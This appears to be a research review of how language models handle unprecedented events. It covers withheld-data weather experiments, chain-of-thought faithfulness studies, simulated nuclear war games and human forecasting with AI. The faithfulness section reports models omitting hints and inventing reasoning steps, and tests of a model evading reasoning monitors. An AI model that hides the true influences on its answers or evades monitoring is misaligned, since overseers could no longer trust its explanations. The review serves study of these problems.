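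Telling every model to widen its ranges might improve the estimates for unseen AI systems, but it could make the extreme epidemic forecasts worse.

### Hurricanes missing from the training data

Nobody can remove every mention of epidemics from a commercial language model's training text and retrain it to see what changes. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable experiment on FourCastNet, an AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* FourCastNet learns from past weather records to predict the state of the atmosphere several hours ahead, then repeats the prediction step to forecast several days ahead.

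The researchers trained one version of the model on records from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every record that contained a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above, which removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained another version that kept all the strong storms but left out a random quarter of the records. They tested both on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 was typical. Nearly all forecasts from the version trained with strong storms reached Category 5 intensity. The version trained without them first predicted that Lee would weaken, and then never predicted that it would exceed about Category 3. This version also predicted weakening when its forecasts started from storms already stronger than any in its training data. Both versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, so an average score would not have revealed the difference.

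FourCastNet did better when it had seen similar storms elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific from the training data, the model still predicted that many storms in that ocean would reach Category 5. The training data had always included storms outside the tropics with equally low air pressure, but these didn't help because different physical processes drive them.

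FourCastNet's forecasts erred towards familiar values, while Llama made the opposite error and extended a familiar pattern beyond what was possible. These results may not hold for other systems, and Sun and colleagues tested only one weather model.

Newer weather models generally do well on severe storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is good evidence for using them, but the study didn't repeat the earlier experiment, which withheld strong storms from training. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a study in *Science Advances* that found physics-based models still outperform AI on record-breaking weather.

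Physics-based models have an advantage with unprecedented storms because their equations apply at any strength. FourCastNet has no such equations built in, and even the version trained on all the data produced winds near the storm's centre that didn't match the pressure. Epidemiologists can also use equations when an outbreak has no precedent, though they must estimate how people will respond to it. Nobody has comparably reliable equations for hyperinflation or war.

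## Whether a model's stated reasoning explains its answer

A shipping company that asks a model whether a strait will close next year can't check the answer until the year is over. If the strait has never closed, the model also has no track record on similar questions, so the company can examine only the reasons the model gives. Many researchers already rely on such reasons. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model computed. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

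### Plausible, valid and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Even in simple arithmetic, an explanation can be plausible and valid but not faithful. Researchers who traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, leaving out the lookup.

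A model may calculate a triangle's longest side as 16, then use the correct value, 13, in a later line without comment, so the final answer is right but doesn't follow from the written steps. A faithful explanation can also contain a bad argument. When Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation and then extended the trend anyway, the text may have accurately recorded the reasoning behind a poor forecast.

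*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback may favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because readers will act on it.

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into testable conditions. Each written step should affect the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, and the text should disclose every critical factor. They add a fourth condition, that the reasoning should be sound. They first say soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. Their first position is better, since anyone looking for errors wants an accurate account of a bad argument.

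### Testing with hints

In the standard test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then ask again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The score is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that mention the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

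Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test to two models. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with published parameters, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint was somebody's opinion, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. People who plan with models give this kind of hint whenever they mention what they expect to happen.

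The rates also depend on how the answers are classified. Young used three automatic methods to classify the same 10,276 switched answers, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. On hints that gave an opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other hardly more often than they would by chance.

Whether a reader checks the chain of thought or the final answer matters more. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 55.4% of cases acknowledging the hint only in the chain of thought. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that a final answer is a short summary that omits most of the reasoning, and that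 a keyword search also counts passing mentions. Either way, the chain of thought is more informative than the final answer.

### Omission or invention

An explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, so those chains had affected the answers even though they never mentioned the hint.

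They also sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in k would mention the hint. If c of n explanations mention it, this chance is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Google's small model Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for two small Llama models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of what looks like unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations would also reach about 90% in 16 attempts, and most users read only one explanation. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

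A model's stated reasoning can include made-up steps, which is worse than leaving something out. Given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, one model worked backwards and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4. Adding detail to that explanation would not fix it, because it describes a calculation the model never did.

### Reading the text to catch misbehaviour

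An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful to a monitor, a person or program that reads it for signs of a particular problem, such as cheating on a test, because the text only has to reveal that problem. Monitoring works best on tasks too long for a model to do without writing anything down, because the text is then part of the computation, as it was in Qwen3-4B's long chains of string operations.

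In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The finding rests largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably, so the finding is weak evidence about ordinary planning questions. It still counts against the hope that explanations will become more revealing as models become more capable.

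### Explanations that predict behaviour

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help somebody guess what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model saw the first model's answer and predicted its answer about another patient who differed in at most two details. It made one prediction with the explanation and one without. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is

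$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, would remove a quarter of the errors and score 0.25. The actual scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

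But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which the first explanation gave readers no reason to expect.

Developers may be able to train models to explain their choices more accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, each with random preferences about features like ceiling height. The training examples showed the choices but never the preferences. When asked how much weight it gave each feature, the model reported weights that correlated at 0.54 with those implied by its choices.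 Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for characters outside those examples. But a choice between two flats with five listed features is much simpler than a judgement about a war, and it has a correct set of weights to train on.

### Right answers and sound reasons

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether correct forecasts rest on real, relevant events. Its benchmark has 345 questions whose outcomes are now known. The model usually forecasts from a date halfway through the period when the question was open, and its search tool hides anything published after that date. The model gives a probability and its sources, and in some settings it also produces a graph of dated events linked by cause and effect.

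After each question resolved, other language models used later reports to build a reference account of what led to the outcome. Source precision is the share of the forecaster's sources that also appear in the reference evidence. Key-event recall is the share of the five most influential reference events that also appear in the forecaster's graph. Two events match if their wording is similar and their dates are within a week of each other.

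Six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, each answered up to 120 of the questions. The researchers dropped any question that opened before a model's training cutoff, which left 525 forecasts per setting.

| Setting | Measure | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, no search | Key-event recall | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search, no graph | Source precision | 63.7% | 61.5% |
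| Search and graph | Source precision | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Search and graph | Key-event recall | 10.8% | 8.0% |

Right answers are only weakly linked to good grounds. When the models used search alone, the relevance of their sources barely differed between right and wrong forecasts. The difference was larger when the models also drew graphs, but for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the wrong forecasts had the more relevant sources. Search raised forecast accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%, and adding the graph lowered it to 64.4%.

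Models can answer forecasting questions correctly without predicting the outcome. Without search, GPT-5.4 got 69.2% of all 120 questions right, but only 52.7% of those that opened after its training cutoff, so some of its other correct answers probably came from memory. With live web access, which may have let them look up outcomes, the models got 88.8% right but recovered only 10.5% of the key events. Models can also find relevant evidence and still answer incorrectly. One day before the questions resolved, GPT-4o recovered nearly as many key events as Gemini 3 Pro, but it got 66.9% of its questions right, compared with Gemini's 79.6%. Chi and colleagues see turning evidence into probabilities as the next bottleneck.

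Recall is low partly because the five events can include some that happened after the forecast date, which the model would have had to predict to within a week. A forecaster also gets no credit for carefully considering a path that events didn't take. The reference accounts contain errors too. When people checked 492 of the events, they accepted 68% and rejected 23% for faults such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the claim. The benchmark also doesn't test faithfulness, because a model could produce a probability first and then draw the graph to fit it.

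### People's explanations

Human forecasters' reasons are only a modest guide to their accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang et al., 2026) studied 55,463 forecasts with written reasons from a geopolitical tournament held between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o scored each explanation for 60 patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. For averages over a forecaster's season, the correlation was 0.51. The scores were better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones.

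Human readers did worse than the automatic scores on a subset of the same forecasts, with a correlation of 0.07 against 0.23. In a second dataset, the two were about equal on single forecasts. The readers favoured long explanations, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. This habit could mislead people judging language models, which can write at any length. The automatic scores may not work for models either, because a model can imitate the style of a careful forecaster without forecasting well.

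These correlations concern the quality of people's reasons, not whether those reasons are faithful. Plunkett and colleagues note that people can explain their own decisions accurately only some of the time. Barez and colleagues still think it is fair to hold models to a higher standard. They argue that investigators can check experts' explanations against documents, and that people don't normally learn to separate their thoughts from their words, as a model might in training. They add that researchers may be able to inspect a model's internal workings but not a person's mind.

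The point about training seems the strongest. A planner can check a model against documents too, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that current inspection methods scale poorly to the largest models. A company choosing between a consultant's forecast and a model's can't inspect the process that produced either one.

### What a planner can check

If the model explains its 10% estimate as double the strait's past rate of four closures in 80 years, the shipping company can confirm the closures in the sources, redo the arithmetic, and ask an expert on the region whether the current dispute justifies the doubling. These checks work even if the explanation isn't faithful, because the quality of the argument doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

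The company can also ask the same question in several new conversations. If preparing is worthwhile above a 5% chance and the estimates range from 2% to 12%, the decision depends on which reply the company read. The company can then change a detail that shouldn't matter, as Mayne and colleagues did with the pedestrians, or leave out its own opinion. If the estimate rises from 10% to 30% when the question says the directors expect a closure, their opinion is affecting the forecast, whether or not the explanation mentions it.

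A stable answer can still be wrong, since a bias from the training text would affect every reply. The model's explanation also doesn't show whether it counted the closures first or picked 10% and then found a calculation to match. If the search results included a betting market's price, the model may have copied it, as GPT-4.5 mostly seems to have done on ForecastBench, and still have written a paragraph about past closures. The company could hide the price and ask again, but it can test only for influences it has thought of.

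## Simulated wars and crises

A government that asks a model for advice in a nuclear crisis can't check how often such advice has been right. Nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, and the crises that came close, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, are few and very different from one another. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives this lack of cases as the reason strategists have long used war games. Players take the roles of governments or commanders and choose moves, and an umpire or a set of rules decides what happens next. Researchers now let language models play because they can repeat a game far more often with models than with people.

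Discussions of the results often merge the complaints that models are aggressive, inconsistent, and wrong. A simulation can measure aggression and inconsistency, but neither shows whether a model is wrong, since an aggressive response can be correct and a model can make the same mistake consistently.

### Eight nations, five models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model play eight invented nations at once for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and could also send messages. A second model described the consequences. In the prompts, the researchers told the players that their actions would have real effects and didn't mention a simulation.

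The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of

$$2^x-4$$

which runs from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. No model de-escalated significantly in any of them, and military strength rose steadily, as in an arms race. GPT-3.5 escalated most. In the scenario without an initial conflict, its average score went from 10.15 to 26.02. (The paper calls this a rise of 256%, but it is 156%.)

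GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions in the same scenario. GPT-3.5's eight nations took nearly 600 actions in each game, which simulated two weeks, so they averaged more than one nuclear attack per game. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without post-training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, and once gave as its reason, "We have it! Let's use it." The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that post-training made the model much more restrained.

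The escalation score is a poor measure of violence. GPT-4 averaged 9.8 with no violent acts, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 despite some nuclear attacks. GPT-4's nations took about three times as many actions, so mild ones such as military posturing added up.

### Making a model escalate less

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), a small open model, Mistral-7B, played a simplified version of the same game. The researchers first changed its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If an option has probability p_i at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

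$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If a model assigns two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the less likely one to 1.2%. In the game, this change reduced the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.96, and a temperature near zero reduced it to 3.33.

Elbaum and Panter then returned to temperature 1 and changed the prompt. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28%, and giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. Scores still rose over the two weeks, but less steeply.

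Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that users can easily change a model's behaviour, but a user who wanted an aggressive plan could probably get one just as easily. A lower temperature makes a model pick its most likely option more often, which helps only if that option is restrained.

They also chose Mistral-7B as a hard test, because they expected a model with little safety training to escalate faster than the models in the original study. But its starting score of 6.37 was lower than GPT-4's 9.8 and GPT-3.5's 20.9 in that study. The game also doesn't measure whether a nation achieves its aims, as they acknowledge, so a nation that disarmed and lost everything could get an excellent score.

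### Models against national security experts

Calling a model aggressive requires a comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same game to 107 national security experts, who played in 21 teams, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which each simulated whole teams. A later revision puts the number of experts at 214. In the game, Chinese militia boats surround an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and the players recommend rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players recommend a response.

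For 13 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. For GPT-4, this was true of 8 actions. With only 21 human teams, however, the comparison could easily miss a gap of 20 percentage points. On the remaining actions, the models differed from the experts and from each other. GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4 to fire on the Chinese boats.

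This study's results are mixed, though later papers cite it as evidence that models are more aggressive than experts. When the models first wrote out a discussion between the players, their choices became more aggressive, which brought them closer to the experts' choices. GPT-3.5 also fired on the boats more often when the prompt included the president's priorities, which put protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation third. It may have been following the order of the list.

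Unlike real teams, the simulated teams had players who made short statements and hardly ever disagreed. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions. So the two models couldn't show how a particular leader would act, which is often the purpose of a war game. Both models are now several generations old.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

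*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. In each game, the players led two rival nuclear powers, one with better technology and more warheads and the other with a larger army.

In each turn, each model first wrote about the situation and how far it could trust its opponent. It then predicted the opponent's next move and stated its confidence in the prediction. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing. The models wrote their reasoning before they chose, but that alone doesn't make it a faithful account of how they made the choice.

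The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Each action also had a number, hidden from the models, on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with a more severe one. Only the player who had the accident knew it was unintended.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices.

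In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest action the models took was "Return to Start Line", chosen 45 times, which Payne counts as reducing the violence without giving anything up. Threats didn't produce concessions either. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of the uses of tactical weapons. To show that the threats had no deterrent effect, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves.

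Real leaders sometimes make concessions, as in 1962, when the United States secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey and so helped to end the Cuban missile crisis. But the rules of Payne's game give players little reason to concede. The side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead wins. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so no compromise can leave both better off. Mutual destruction ends the game only if both sides choose all-out war in the same turn. If a player never concedes, this may reflect a general tendency to avoid concessions, or a response to earlier turns in which restraint lost territory.

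### What deadlines changed

Some scenarios had a final turn after which the side that was behind would lose, while others could run for up to 40 turns. The table excludes games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) |

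GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but without one it mostly showed restraint while its opponents took territory. The percentages rest on only four to eight games each. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least as uneven as Claude's would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the same is true of GPT-5.2's. The two results also aren't independent, because half of Claude's games were against GPT-5.2. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

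In the deadline games, models also had to forecast an opponent whose behaviour changed. In one game, GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns. Gemini cited this record and predicted a large conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes on military targets, and an accident turned them into all-out war. Gemini had extrapolated from a pattern that then changed, as models did with epidemics and prices.

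In a second game, Gemini's forecast was nearly right, although Payne describes the game as the same kind of failure. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat, GPT-5.2 chose a "Final Nuclear Warning", and the all-out war that followed was another accident.

Payne suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a deadline can overcome this reluctance. Rivera and colleagues' result for GPT-4-Base is consistent with this explanation, though Payne acknowledges that outsiders can't prove it. Safety tests should vary the time pressure, because a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another.

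### Nuclear decisions as single questions

A long game makes it hard to tell what caused a choice, since every turn depends on the earlier ones. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead asked separate multiple-choice questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis and 25 each about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by naming different countries as the decision-maker and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options reshuffled each time.

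The escalation questions offered five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The models chose to threaten nuclear force fairly often but chose to use it in under 2% of answers. The table counts both as nuclear answers.

| What varied | Effect on the share of nuclear answers |
|---|---|
| The model | From 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) |
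| The country making the decision | From 10% (United States) to 31% (North Korea) |
| Sentences saying that the state's survival is at risk and raising a strategic nuclear strike | From −1.3 points (Llama) to +8.3 (DeepSeek) |
| The same, but raising a tactical strike | Significant only for DeepSeek (+5.4 points) |

The first pair of added sentences significantly affected three of the eight models: DeepSeek, GPT-5.2 (+4.2 points) and GLM (+4.1). The order of the options mattered little in these questions. Each of the five positions received between 16.5% and 22.7% of the answers, compared with the 20% expected if order had no effect.

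The effect of the country may reflect real differences in nuclear policy rather than bias. A quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But the pattern may not be stable across tests. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark, with different models and options, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games, but chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in the benchmark. Part of the difference comes from counting games in one study and answers in the other. Each player in Payne's games made about 16 decisions on average. If each carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, a player would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28% of its appearances. The rest of the gap probably comes from the deadlines and from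 rules that reward the more severe action.

A model that is restrained in a crisis may be less cooperative elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. That result may be partly due to the format, which offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When the researchers repeated some of the questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

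### The same question, a different answer

A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five-way agreement is a demanding standard, since a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt would reach only about 44%. It is more worrying for a user that the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24% of the prompts.

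Every model ran at temperature 1. A lower temperature would probably have reduced the disagreement, but it would have hidden the model's uncertainty without resolving it. A user who always gets the same answer can't tell whether the model would have given it 95% or 55% of the time at temperature 1.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) studied answers that models wrote in their own words. According to Jensen and colleagues, it also found that rewording a prompt, or just running it again, changed the decisions, so the answer format doesn't seem to be the cause of the inconsistency.

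The language of a prompt can affect a model's decisions even when the strategic position is the same. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models play a game between two invented states, only one of which has nuclear weapons, and compared their decisions in different languages after identical earlier rounds. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The difference could reflect what people have written in Japanese about nuclear weapons.

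Inconsistency and aggression don't always go together. DeepSeek was among the most aggressive models on the escalation questions, but 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones, so many of its threats look like unstable choices rather than a settled policy. Gemini, the most consistent model, chose both nuclear use and "no escalation" more often than any other model, so a single aggressiveness score would describe it poorly.

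### How real and how new these crises are

A model that recognises a war game may play to win. In the game used to compare languages, launching nuclear weapons destroys the opponent and wins outright, so a strike is a good move under the rules. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine models took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

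Calling something a game can therefore change whether a model answers, but it is less clear whether it also changes what the model recommends. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference when they told their models that the players were only role-playing as military leaders. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the consequences were real, but the models may still have treated the scenario as a game, because the colour-named nations and fixed list of 27 actions strongly suggested one.

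These crises may also be much less new to the models than they seem. A nuclear war between great powers would be unprecedented, but people have written about the possibility since 1945. Panda and Reddie argue that this literature covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training text. Novels and films probably add to the imbalance, since crises that end quietly are less dramatic. Rivera and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in 2024 and said that it needed testing. Nobody has yet tested it by training otherwise identical models with and without this literature.

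Payne's scenario is especially familiar. One leader is a young, Harvard-educated president with early failures in foreign policy, and the other is a party leader of humble origins who likes dramatic gestures. A model trained on accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis will almost certainly recognize Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne replies that three models given the same descriptions behaved in three different ways, so the Cold War parallels can't have dictated their choices. This shows that the parallels weren't the only influence, but each model may still have drawn on the same history in its own way. Payne also notes that a crisis without historical parallels would test something else. That missing test would bear most directly on how models handle unprecedented situations.

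Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide data about models and not about human conflict. This is a good reason not to use the results to predict how Washington and Beijing would behave. It is a weaker objection to using them to predict what a model would advise an official to do, since that requires data about models.

### When is a choice wrong?

GPT-5.2 showed restraint in Payne's open-ended games and lost every time, so by the rules of the game its restraint was a mistake. In a real crisis, the same restraint might be the best available policy. Calling a choice wrong requires knowing what would have happened under the alternatives.

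Suppose a nuclear threat would protect something worth V with probability s, but would start a nuclear war costing C with probability r. If everything else is equal, the threat is worthwhile only if

$$r<\frac{sV}{C}$$

If the war would be 1,000 times as bad as the loss, and the threat works 90% of the time, the threat is worth making only if r, the risk that it leads to war, is below 0.09%. Distinguishing a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.2% would take data from several thousand comparable crises. A model's recommendation to make a threat may reflect recklessness or a very low estimate of the risk, and no existing record could show which.

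Inconsistent answers can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model answers the same prompt five times and gives both nuclear and non-nuclear answers, at least one must be wrong if one kind is better. Models gave such mixed answers on 24% of the benchmark's escalation prompts, so at least about 5% of the answers to escalation prompts were wrong, unless both kinds were equally good. The true share could be far higher, because five identical answers can all be wrong.

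Jensen and colleagues didn't collect human answers to their questions but recommend that later studies do. Comparing models with experts would show whether models threaten nuclear war more readily and whether they change their answers more often. The comparison wouldn't show whose answers were right, since no expert has seen a nuclear war between great powers.

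## People and institutions that plan with language models

When a government or a company consults a model, a person usually reads the answer and then decides, so tests of a model on its own don't show how well people plan with it. The model's effect on planning also depends on whether people ask it to estimate what will happen, list what could happen, or recommend what to do. For example, a manufacturer that ships parts through a canal might ask how likely the canal is to close next year, what else could interrupt its supplies, or whether to sign with another supplier.

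Researchers can score an estimate once they know the outcome, but they can't score a list of scenarios in the same way because most of the scenarios never happen. A choice is even harder to judge, since the best available option can turn out badly.

### Estimating what will happen

In November 2023, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park et al., 2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the dollar's price in roubles and the number of commercial flights in operation on New Year's Eve. One group had a chatbot running GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a chatbot running an older, weaker model, instructed not to make forecasts.

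The average error, in standard deviations of the control group's answers, was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecaster instructions (24% lower) and 0.64 with the biased ones (28% lower). It's odd that the biased instructions helped as much as the superforecaster ones. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected this result. Without it, the improvements were 41% and 29% respectively, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data.

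Much of the benefit may come from having a plausible number to start from. Few people know how many commercial flights operate on a given day, and the people using the biased assistant had the smallest errors on that question even though the assistant's own forecast was 46% too high. Every group in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have done unaided.

People may not improve the predictions of newer models. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well models and people predicted which project in a pair would raise more money, using 30 technology projects that were still raising funds on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking. The correlations for three investors with business degrees ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the combined ranking of 346 managers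 had a correlation of 0.19. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered Gemini's correlation to 0.67, which Csaszar and colleagues call an "augmentation trap".

The trap comes from averaging rankings that people and models made separately, and no investor worked with a model. Correlation also penalizes confusing two failures as much as missing the biggest success. The managers' top five picks captured 85% of the available money, about the same as those of several of the best models, while the best investor's captured 50%. The paper's discussion compares the models only with the best investor on this measure. For somebody who can fund five projects, the managers were about as useful as the models. However, amounts raised ranged from $10 to nearly $500,000, so one or two projects could decide the result.

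The value of human adjustments to automated forecasts seems to depend on the setting. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment in retail, where automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon short, and people improved the forecasts when conditions were stable and the horizon long. The experiment may not have used language models. Its results contradict the common assumption that human judgement helps most when uncertainty is greatest, but uncertainty about next week's demand for groceries is very different from uncertainty about a war.

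### What people do with a model's answer

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had small teams forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket, some with a language model and some without. Each person entered their own forecast. Ming then grouped the people who had a model by how they used it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
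|---|---|---|
| No model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Together, the people with a model averaged about 0.136, hardly better than those without one. The nine who checked a guess scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Ming attributes this to their using the model to settle on what they already believed. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, would make this worse. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) similarly concludes that a model's usefulness to managers depends on its ability to question flawed premises.

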